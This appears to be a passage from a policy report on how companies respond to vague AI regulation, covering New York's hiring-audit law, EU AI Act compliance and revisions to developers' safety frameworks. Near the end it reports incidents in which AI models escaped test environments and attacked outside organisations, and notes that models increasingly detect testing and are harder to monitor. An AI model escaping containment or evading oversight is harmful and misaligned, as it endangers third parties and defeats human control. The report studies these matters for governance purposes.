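Some postponement seems reasonable given how late the standards were, but the way lawmakers did it is harder to defend. For eight months after the Commission's proposal, companies had to plan for a deadline that might be postponed, and those that took it seriously were hurt most. They would have fared better under a condition like the one for medical devices. For example, lawmakers could have given the extra time only to providers that had registered their systems and filed a testing plan by August 2026.

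### Colorado and South Korea

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required developers and users of high-risk AI to take "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination by those systems, starting in February 2026. In August 2025, the state's lawmakers postponed the start to 30 June 2026. In May 2026, they replaced the law with a narrower one that starts on 1 January 2027.

A company that had prepared for the original duties did worse than one that only had to adapt to a new standard, because some of its work no longer had any legal purpose. In the earlier example, suppose there is a 40% chance that lawmakers make the whole €10 million system useless and the company has to build another. Building now then costs €14 million on average, and waiting is cheaper if the chance of postponement is above 20%.

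South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on schedule on 22 January 2026, but the government promised not to fine anyone for at least a year. As of early December 2026, companies must therefore comply but don't yet face fines for breaches. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), so even the end of the grace period will hardly change a large company's financial incentive to comply.

Unlike a postponement, a grace period lets companies that prepared on time tell customers they are obeying a law already in force. It also lets the authorities find out which duties cause trouble before they punish anyone. But European payment firms had a grace period of fifteen months, and when it ended, most of their online card payments in the median country still broke the rules.

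## How have employers and smaller AI developers responded to AI rules?

New York City's Local Law 144 has regulated automated hiring tools since July 2023, so it offers evidence of what employers do once a vague AI duty applies. Most employers have published nothing under the law. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its software, so those that published nothing have not necessarily broken it. Developers have to make a similar judgment about their own systems under the AI Act.

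### What Local Law 144 requires

An employer that uses a covered tool to choose among applicants must have an independent auditor check the tool every year for bias by sex and by race or ethnicity. The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The employer has these duties, even though it usually rents the software, because most vendors are outside the city's jurisdiction.

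The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If 600 men and 400 women apply for a job and the CV program shortlists 100 men (16.7%) and 50 women (12.5%), the impact ratio for women is 0.75. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination, though this "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 complies by publishing the figure, though the employer may be violating other discrimination law.

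The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it, says a tool does so if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the CV program's score 40% of the weight, and an interview and a work sample 30% each, is covered. The employer is exempt if each gets a third and the score never overrules the other two, but outsiders can't see which weights an employer uses.

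In *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) read the 46 public comments on the final draft of the city's rules. Civil society groups frequently asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test, warning that employers would use it to declare themselves exempt. The city kept the test, as industry wanted.

### Few audits, and no way to count violations

Two months after the law took effect, Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* identified five companies that had published audit results. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports a more systematic search. In October and November 2023, 155 trained students looked for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined applicant might. After checks and follow-up emails, the researchers had audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs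 in New York, 14 had an audit and 12 had a notice.

Wright and colleagues call the rest "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether the company has broken the law. They list seven possible explanations, and the company's legal position depends on which one applies.

| Why the students found nothing | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no automated tool | No |
| It uses a covered tool but doesn't know about the law | Yes |
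| It has decided that its tool isn't covered | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it off its website | Yes |
| It sends applicants the notice by email or post | Not by doing that, but the audit summary must still be online |
| It posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly, since the summary must be "clear and conspicuous" |

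The second row describes ignorance, the fourth inability, and the fifth strategic silence. The third could be an honest reading of the law or a convenient one, and it seems to be common. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Employers that believe they are exempt may have been more willing to reply than those with something to hide, so the true share could be quite different.

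Several employers posted statements that they did not rely solely on automated tools, but that alone doesn't exempt them from the law. They had either misread the rules or hoped that others would. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer saying that its tool wasn't covered. It may have been overcomplying, or protecting itself in case its interpretation was wrong.

The sample came from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed notices that employers send only to applicants.

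### Why an employer might hide an audit

Suppose an employer's audit shows a ratio of 0.7. If the employer publishes the result, rejected applicants and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, can use it as evidence against the employer. If it doesn't, it risks a fine of up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. With a 5% chance of being caught, the expected fine is at most about $27,000 a year, which may be much less than the cost of a discrimination suit. The maximum could be higher, because the law doesn't specify whether violations are counted per tool, per applicant or per job advert. An employer can also avoid the problem by never commissioning an audit.

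The auditors' accounts fit this reasoning. Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023. Wright and colleagues, who drew on the same interviews, report that several audit providers had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. The auditors also thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violated the four-fifths rule. Yet only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected were below the rule's threshold of 0.8. One employer had taken down a report with two low ratios before the study began, though this may have been because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

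Later evidence suggests that selective publication was less complete than it first appeared. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every public audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier count, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios and only one has to be below 0.8 for the audit to be included in the 53%. Still, employers and vendors published many audits containing a ratio that could have created legal risk. Strategic silence certainly happened, but nobody knows whether it explains a tenth of the missing audits or most of them.

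Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies, although an industry report says that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Some of that software just stores applications, so the gap between the two figures doesn't show how many companies broke the rules.

### What the audits measured

Some employers that wanted to comply had trouble doing so. Auditors need data from vendors, but the law doesn't require vendors to cooperate. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that getting vendors to cooperate was among the biggest obstacles to compliance, and two others said that non-disclosure agreements had kept them from getting the data. Another described a client that had no records of applicants' sex and assumed an even split because the US population is about half male and half female.

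The rules also leave many choices to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) lists among them how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor interviewed by Groves and colleagues said that anyone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows of data that gave "stellar results".

Gerchick and colleagues found that 16% of the reports used test data instead of real applicants' records. In some cases the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Such an audit can't show whether the tool discriminates, because the tool didn't produce the scores. Employers may also rely on data pooled from other companies that use the same tool, so a report may cover few or none of the employer's own decisions.

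Missing data is a more widespread problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' sex or race was unknown, and the auditor left those applicants out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom *s* were selected, and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between

s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x).

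In the CV example, suppose another 100 applicants did not state their sex. If all 100 were women, the selection rate for women could range from 50/500 (10%) to 150/500 (30%), and the impact ratio from 0.6 to 1.8. In the published audits, the lower bound calculated this way is below 0.8 for 70% of the ratios. This is a worst case, because missing applicants rarely all belong to one group. If they resemble the known applicants, the share falls to 28%. An employer that honestly publishes a ratio of 0.9 may therefore still not know whether its tool is fair.

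Averages can also hide discrimination. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study of hiring tools that can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role.

The law requires a new audit every year, but Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers may have stopped using the tool, and others may have stopped complying, as some websites did after the GDPR deadline. Several of the 2024 reports appeared to reuse data from the same period as the previous audit. That looks like minimal compliance, since the employer gets a new document without learning anything new about the tool.

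The studies found a few signs of real change. One employer told Wright and colleagues that, because of Local Law 144, it did not use automated tools for jobs in New York, though it used them elsewhere. This protects New York applicants only if the recruiters who replaced the tools are less biased. Some auditors said that clients had begun documenting their AI systems and discussing them more widely within the company. These auditors also sold advice on responsible AI, so they had an interest in saying that their advice worked. None of the studies shows that a vendor made a tool fairer because of the law, or that employers rejected fewer applicants unfairly.

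### How the city enforced the law

The city relied on complaints, but an applicant who sees no notice usually can't know that a tool was used, let alone how much weight it had. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published their study in 2024, and a year later Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% of them never reached the department. The department had found one problem when it checked the published audits of 32 companies, but the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.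 The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

These findings concern companies that had published something. They suggest that publishing a bad audit carried little risk, and that hiding one carried even less. Calfee and Craswell's model predicts little compliance when enforcement is this unlikely. The New York record fits that prediction, but employers faced both weak enforcement and the "substantially assist" test from the first day, so the effects of the two can't be separated.

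Enforcement may become stronger. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and agreed to interview companies and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, along with more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. It also lists algorithmic decisions among the department's priorities. If many employers publish audits in 2027 with the law's wording unchanged, that would be good evidence that weak enforcement was the reason few had done so before.

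Law firms and auditors are already advising employers to prepare. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt tell employers to expect stronger and more structured enforcement. The article appeared on the blog of DCI Consulting, which produced about a fifth of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. The warning may well be right, but DCI gains from it, much as the personnel consultants in Edelman's history gained when employers feared discrimination suits.

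### What managers say they would do

Yong Suk Lee, Benjamin Larsen and co-authors tested managers' intentions in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (2019), an online experiment with more than a thousand managers in the US. They randomly assigned each manager to read about one kind of regulation or none. The regulations were a general AI law like the proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act; rules from the agency responsible for the manager's industry; existing law that applied to AI, such as liability for accidents and civil rights law; and a data privacy law like California's. The managers then answered questions about how they would use AI and spend an AI budget.

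Managers who had read about regulation gave more importance to safety, privacy, bias and transparency. They also intended to use less AI. They put more of the budget into developing an AI strategy, which included ethical questions, and less into training staff and buying AI software.

Because the assignment was random, the information about regulation probably caused these differences, but it is less clear what they mean for conduct. Managers who have just read about a law may give the answer they think is responsible, and their budget choices had no consequences for them. A real company could spend the strategy money on testing or on a consultant's presentation. The experiment also predates ChatGPT, and commercial pressure to adopt AI has grown greatly since then.

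The employers in New York faced an actual law and could have spent money on audits, but few visibly did. They aren't the same people as the managers in the experiment, and some had no duty to audit. The contrast is still a reason to treat surveys of intentions as evidence of what managers think regulation is for, not of what they will do.

### Judging one's own system under the AI Act

Under the AI Act, the provider of a system must first work out whether it is high-risk. In *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), appliedAI, a German organisation that helps companies adopt AI, tried to classify 106 AI systems used in business. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% not, but could not tell for the remaining 40%. The share of high-risk systems in the sample could therefore be between 18% and 58%.

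Even people who knew the law well could not classify some of the systems. They worked from drafts, and the final Act and its 2026 amendment have since changed the tests. But the official guidelines on classification were late, and a small company is unlikely to do better than these specialists did. appliedAI selected the systems, which may not represent the European market.

In an earlier appliedAI survey of 113 European AI start-ups, published in December 2022, a third expected their systems to count as high-risk, compared with the Commission's estimate of 5% to 15% of all AI systems. About 16% said they were considering giving up AI or moving outside the EU. Lawmakers were still negotiating the Act, which gave start-ups a reason to sound alarmed, and the survey can't show how many of them left.

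For *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues interviewed 15 people in Ireland and the UK whose employers already used AI in their core business. Thirteen described a rush to introduce AI without properly considering the risks. Eleven mentioned a lack of AI-specific standards, eight mentioned a lack of tools for assessing AI, and five were confused about how the AI Act would affect them. Ten said they had to trust blindly that their suppliers complied. A New York employer is in roughly the same position when its vendor won't share its data.

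These companies seem to have adopted AI before governing it. Three interviewees mentioned new AI councils or steering committees, while six mentioned a lack of systematic testing for bias. A council may lead to testing later, or it may remain symbolic compliance. The researchers found the interviewees through their own professional networks, and only three worked at companies with fewer than 1,000 employees, so the study provides little evidence about start-ups. The smallest companies probably have fewer committees and fewer people available for testing.

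If a system's use is on the Act's high-risk list, its developer has to register even if it considers the system harmless, so it will leave more of a record than a New York employer does. But if the developer decides that the use isn't on the list, it registers nothing, and outsiders will face the same null compliance as in New York.

### What developers write on Hugging Face

Small developers' public statements show similar uncertainty. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found that only 1,394 Hugging Face description pages, about one in 3,000, mentioned the AI Act. About 81% of these contained claims about compliance or responsibility, often in a sentence or two, and nine contained an argument that the Act, or part of it, did not apply.

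In one of the nine, a developer said its model wasn't general-purpose because training had used fewer than 10²³ operations, which it described as the Act's threshold. That number comes from non-binding Commission guidelines, and the Act's definition contains no such threshold. Falling outside the definition also wouldn't exempt the model from duties that depend on its use. Another developer labelled its work "uncertified" because no authority existed to certify it, but the Act doesn't require such a certificate for most high-risk uses. These look like honest mistakes, since both developers had evidently thought about the law and neither had much reason to advertise a misreading.

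The lack of compliance information on the other pages is much harder to interpret. Some developers are exempt or think they are, some probably haven't heard of the Act, and others may keep their compliance documents somewhere else.

Developers document what helps people use their work. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite a study that scored 100 model descriptions against the Act's documentation requirements for high-risk systems. The descriptions usually included technical details but largely lacked safety information. In another study, which covered 11,682 popular datasets, only 3.5% of the descriptions gave the source of the data and 6.8% had a section on bias and limitations. Most of these developers had no legal duty to provide such information, but a company that builds a hiring tool from these models and datasets will need it and may find that nobody recorded it.

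Other users rarely put pressure on developers. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found 15 discussions alleging a violation of the Act, and one person had started ten of them. In three of those ten, other users reported that person for spam. People have also begun building products that help others comply with the Act. Of the 171 applications whose pages mentioned the Act, 75 were tools of this kind, and 57 had statements about compliance or responsibility.

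The clearest change of conduct in the study was the retirement of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two older image generators. Their owner said it retired them partly "to get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements" under the Act. It also said it wanted to tidy up its range of models, so the law may only have hastened retirements that would have happened anyway. People who had already downloaded the models could keep using them.

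## How have the largest AI developers responded to vague safety duties?

Small developers leave little public evidence of how they interpret the AI Act, but the largest publish and revise safety frameworks and publicly sign or refuse codes. Most of the largest developers signed the EU's Code of Practice in 2025. But by January 2026 no major provider had published the summary of training data that the Act already required for new models, and developers that revised their frameworks weakened more commitments than they strengthened. Several also added safeguards to their models, though the clearest cases came before either the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models or California's SB 53 applied.

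### Who signed the Code

When the duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, more than two dozen companies had signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It called the copyright provisions overreach and said other parts would harm innovation. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the Act. The big Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, had not signed either.

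Meta's first complaint is surprising, since the Code is much more specific than the Act. A company that refuses to sign has the same legal duties but only the Act's general wording to guide it, and the Commission warned that such companies could expect more questions. The second complaint makes more sense. If the Code goes beyond the Act, companies that sign are publicly promising to do things the law doesn't require. Google signed while complaining that the Act and the Code could slow AI in Europe, so companies that sign don't necessarily agree with the rules. Refusing to sign also isn't evidence that a company's models are less safe.

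Meta's 2026 safety framework contained 57 new commitments, the most of any revision counted in *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers change these frameworks. California's SB 53 had by then made such a framework compulsory for large developers, so the law may have secured commitments from Meta that a voluntary European document could not. But Meta already had a framework before SB 53, and it might have expanded it anyway as its models improved.

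### Products held back from Europe

Developers have often released AI products later in Europe than elsewhere, but the best-known delays began before the duties for general-purpose models applied. The companies mostly blamed other laws. Questions from the Irish privacy regulator delayed Google's chatbot Bard, which reached the EU in July 2023, about four months after its first launch. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. The features reached European iPhones in spring 2025. Meta paused the European launch of its AI assistant in June 2024, after the Irish regulator objected to its plan to train on users' posts, and launched a limited version in March 2025.

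All three products eventually arrived, so these companies only delayed their launches. Meta came closer to withdrawing with its Llama models. In July 2024 it said it would keep models that handle both images and text out of the EU because European regulation was too unpredictable. Its licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, still denied companies based in the EU the right to use such models directly. This fits the prediction that some firms will leave a market when they can't tell what its law requires. But Meta was mainly arguing with privacy regulators at the time, so the uncertainty it complained of came largely from the GDPR.

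It is hard to tell whether the Commission's power to fine developers, which it gained on 2 August 2026, has kept any model out of Europe. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Commission declined to say which versions of the leading models were available in the EU. Even a complete list of release dates would not rule out other explanations for a model's absence, such as a shortage of servers or a privacy dispute.

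### The missing training-data summaries

Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of the content it used for training. This is one of the Act's clearer duties, because the AI Office issued a six-page form for it in July 2025. Providers use the form to report who made the model, where the data came from (public datasets, private datasets, web scraping, users or other AI models), and how they respected copyright holders' objections and removed illegal content.

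In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for public summaries of training content and found five by 12 January 2026. None came from a major provider, although many major providers had released updated models since the form for these summaries appeared.

They also developed a way to tell useful summaries from empty ones. They reviewed research on technical documentation, chose six qualities (clarity, completeness, consistency, correctness, accessibility and comprehension), and turned them into 242 measures. Of these, 46 concern scraped data, because photographers and newspapers can't enforce their rights without knowing whether a company took their work. A provider could comply symbolically by filling in the form with phrases too general for anyone to act on, and counting published summaries wouldn't be enough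 to detect this.

Vague wording can explain only part of the gap. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so a provider might argue that its latest release is an update of an old model. A provider also has a commercial reason to delay, since a detailed summary could help authors and publishers who are suing it. New York employers had a similar reason not to publish their bias audits. Until August 2026, nobody could fine a provider for failing to publish a summary.

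Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported in late August 2026 that many developers had given only sketchy information about their training data or none at all. That week the Commission sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said it had written to those that had not published a training-data summary or had ignored its informal questions, so the number of letters doesn't show how many summaries were missing. Most British websites fixed their cookie banners after hearing from the regulator. Repeating the January search now would show how many AI companies likewise published a summary after getting a letter.

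### What the safety frameworks promise

AI companies began publishing safety frameworks before the laws that now require them. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, more companies promised to write one. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores.

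Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve companies would have scored 54%.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment (safeguards and monitoring) | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
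| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Technical uncertainty is a poor excuse for these scores, because companies can copy governance practices from other industries without first solving a hard scientific problem, such as how to test reliably for a dangerous capability.

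All twelve developers scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Lawmakers left the detail to developers, but many of the developers' thresholds rely on words like "severe" and "acceptable", which are no more precise than the wording of the Act. Most also left the most important steps to their later discretion, for example by saying they "may consider" pausing development. Several measure risk against what competitors have already released. If every company does that, each can cite the others to justify lowering its own safeguards.

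Stelling and colleagues scored companies on their written commitments, so a score of 18% doesn't measure how safe a company is in practice. A developer could run excellent tests and score badly because it never promised to run them, or score well and then break its promises. The benchmark is also demanding, and it comes from earlier work involving SaferAI, the organisation where they worked. Readers who think nuclear power is the wrong model for software will give the overall percentages less weight. That objection applies less to the 54% figure, which is based on promises that at least one AI company has made.

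### How developers changed their promises

A developer can delete an inconvenient commitment in the next version. Zhu collected the public versions of the same kind of document from twelve developers and traced individual commitments through twelve revisions by seven of them, 710 entries in all. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how binding it was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow a bad result.

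Zhu checked how clearly companies disclosed each material change in their own accounts of the revisions, such as changelogs or blog posts. In the eight revisions that came with an account, companies clearly announced 140 of 392 material changes (36%). They partly announced 134 (34%), for example by saying that safeguard requirements had become less prescriptive without saying which ones. They did not mention the other 118 (30%). The share of "silent" changes is therefore 64% under the strict measure, which includes partly announced changes, and 30% under the lenient one, which includes only unmentioned changes.

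| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Silent (strict measure) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
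| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |
| xAI, four revisions | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account published |

Some of the changes are significant. Google DeepMind had set a threshold at AI that substantially speeds up research, for example to double the 2020–2024 rate. The later version refers only to "historical rates", which gives outsiders nothing to measure, yet the company said it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside research and government access. In the next version it only reserved the option of third-party evaluation, and it did not list this change among the twelve items in its changelog.

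Of the changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. That share falls to 48% if the 173 commitments that developers added are included and all counted as strengthening. Neither figure measures the net effect on safety, because a promise to pause a dangerous project counts the same as a promise to publish a summary. Some of the weakened commitments may also have been impractical or useless.

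Zhu's evidence that companies disclose weakened commitments less often than strengthened ones is harder to explain away. On the strict measure, companies did not mention 70% of weakened commitments and 52% of strengthened ones, and weakened commitments went unmentioned more often in seven of the eight revisions. Zhu infers no intent, and the people who write changelogs may simply be proud of what they added, but the effect on readers is the same either way.

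The coding has weaknesses. A Claude model did the first pass, and Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and spot-checked the rest. Later checks also used Claude models, and no second person coded the documents independently. Claude models may make the same mistakes as one another, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study. When two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 entries, they agreed well on which changes were material, but less well on whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly, the distinction the strict figure depends on. Even so, their strict rates were 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58% on the same sample.

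The 64% figure excludes five Anthropic revisions for which the company published a marked-up copy showing every edit. It also excludes xAI, which explained nothing. The figure therefore describes companies that wrote an account of their changes in their own words. Anthropic did not publish a marked-up copy for its largest revision, from version 2.2 to 3.0, but it explained at length why it was loosening commitments it had made regardless of what its competitors did.

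### What SB 53 changed

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change to its framework. Developers left 60% of changes undisclosed in the three revisions before the law took effect in January 2026, and about 67% in the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to show that disclosure got worse, but there is no sign that it improved. The EU Code has a similar weakness. It calls for a changelog explaining how and why a framework changed, but a few general sentences can satisfy it.

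The clearest product of SB 53 is the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published in December 2025, just before the law took effect. Its promise to explain material updates within 30 days closely follows the law's wording, and it goes slightly further by including an itemised changelog. But Anthropic has withdrawn the first three versions, so readers can't check the changelog against them. Anthropic also moved its security-audit commitments from its main safety framework into this document, but did not connect the two when it described the revision. It is unclear from the documents whether this gives the audits more legal force or separates Anthropic's safety work from its compliance with California law.

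xAI's conduct raises a different question. Zhu found no public account of its June 2026 revision, which made 44 material changes, 24 of which weakened, removed or moved a commitment. If the law required a justification, xAI should have published one. But SB 53 doesn't define a material modification, and Zhu counts changes to single commitments while the law refers to the framework as a whole. Zhu does not accuse xAI of breaking the law.

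The best-known alleged breach concerns OpenAI. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability "High", and the Midas Project read the framework as requiring safeguards at that level against the model deceiving or working against its developer. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also act on their own over long periods, and that its tests suggested GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

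Lawmakers wrote SB 53 so that developers would define their own duties, and OpenAI wrote the disputed sentence. Only a court could decide whose reading is right. The dispute also gives other developers a reason to commit to less in writing. California can fine a developer for violating its own framework, so stating an exact threshold carries a risk that a vague one avoids. Zhu found that thresholds often lost their numbers in revision. This fits the incentive, but developers were also loosening their frameworks before SB 53. Among revisions with an account, weakening made up 78% of changes to existing commitments in the earlier ones and 72% in the later ones.

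### Where developers did invest in safety

The strongest evidence that developers have invested in safety comes from their model releases. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May, it added filters for dangerous questions and stronger protection against theft of the model. OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT agent in July. Both companies changed their products because of inconclusive tests, so their safety frameworks were not purely symbolic.

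The two companies seem more likely to have acted out of fear of a disaster, and of the lawsuits that would follow, than because of legal duties already in force or customer demand. The EU's duties did not start until August 2025, SB 53 was still only a bill, and the companies were following policies they had written earlier. Few customers pay extra for a chatbot that refuses questions about pathogens, and such filters also block some harmless questions. The companies may also have been preparing for the law. They had seen drafts of the Code by then, and a company that expects a duty next year may prefer to build the safeguard once.

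These safeguards are also evidence that some frameworks affect what developers do. A developer that had promised only to consider precautions could have released the same model without these safeguards. But a company can change or drop a voluntary policy whenever it wants, so revisions that nobody notices are a concern.

Outside evaluation is harder to judge because the published document might look the same whether the evaluator had a few days with a restricted version of the model or months with full access. The few days could be enough to meet the Code's requirement for independent evaluators. Testing has also become less informative because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, as Bengio and colleagues warn. A developer could therefore learn less each year about what its model will do after release, even if it spends more on testing.

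Spending and staffing figures would help show whether companies are investing in safety or producing paperwork, but neither SB 53 nor the public part of the Code requires a company to publish a safety budget. Even a large budget would not be clear evidence of investment in safety, because a security team protects the company's trade secrets as well as the public, and a compliance team may spend its time on documents.

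In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies had signed the Code and had long-standing frameworks, and Anthropic's had scored highest of the twelve, so a good framework did not ensure a secure test environment. The incidents don't show that these companies are the least careful developers, because a company that tests its models' hacking skills more often and reports what goes wrong will have more known accidents than one that does neither.

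### The AI Office's first questions

According to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Virkkunen confirmed the requests to Euractiv two days later. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) dates the Commission's public confirmation to 1 September.

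The number of companies also causes confusion, because the figure of more than 30 refers to the questions about copyright. The safety questions went to some developers of the most advanced models, but Virkkunen did not name them or say how many there were. She said the Commission had left out some providers because it had already been in close contact with them.

The Commission's safety questions covered how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. A company's framework may include little about these matters. If a company ignores such a request, the Commission can send another and then fine it for not answering. These letters have an advantage over published documents because a false or partial answer is riskier for a company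 than a vague framework.

In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. By November the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response, Uuk reported. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The answers could show whether the incidents led to investment in safety, but the companies have not published them.

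Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open in December or January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). But a spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

The Commission had sounded much tougher in September. Cornelißen reports that its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told providers to "get their house in order" and noted that it could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Developers may discount such warnings because Regnier had also ruled out a pause in the AI Act four months before the Commission proposed one. They may also doubt the Commission's capacity, since Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 officials work on AI safety. That is a small team to examine every frontier developer, though it is large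 enough to investigate two of them.

A bigger obstacle is that the Act may not cover the incidents at all. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers told reporters in October that both escapes had happened during testing. The Commission can answer that Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the AI Act, according to Euractiv, either because it thought the duty applied or because it did not want to test whether it did.

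The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the law better, since a model that breaks into a company's systems does the same damage before release as after. But the exemption's wording favours the developers' reading. If that reading prevails, a developer that keeps its most dangerous model in-house could have fewer duties to the AI Office than a competitor that releases a weaker one.

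## When does a vague duty lead to real safety work?

Open-ended duties have sometimes made firms safer, mostly where outsiders could measure the harm. The best evidence comes from management-based regulation, which requires a firm to study a risk and plan how to reduce it but lets the firm choose the methods. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) contrasts this approach with rules that require a particular technology, such as a filter, or a particular result, such as a limit on emissions.

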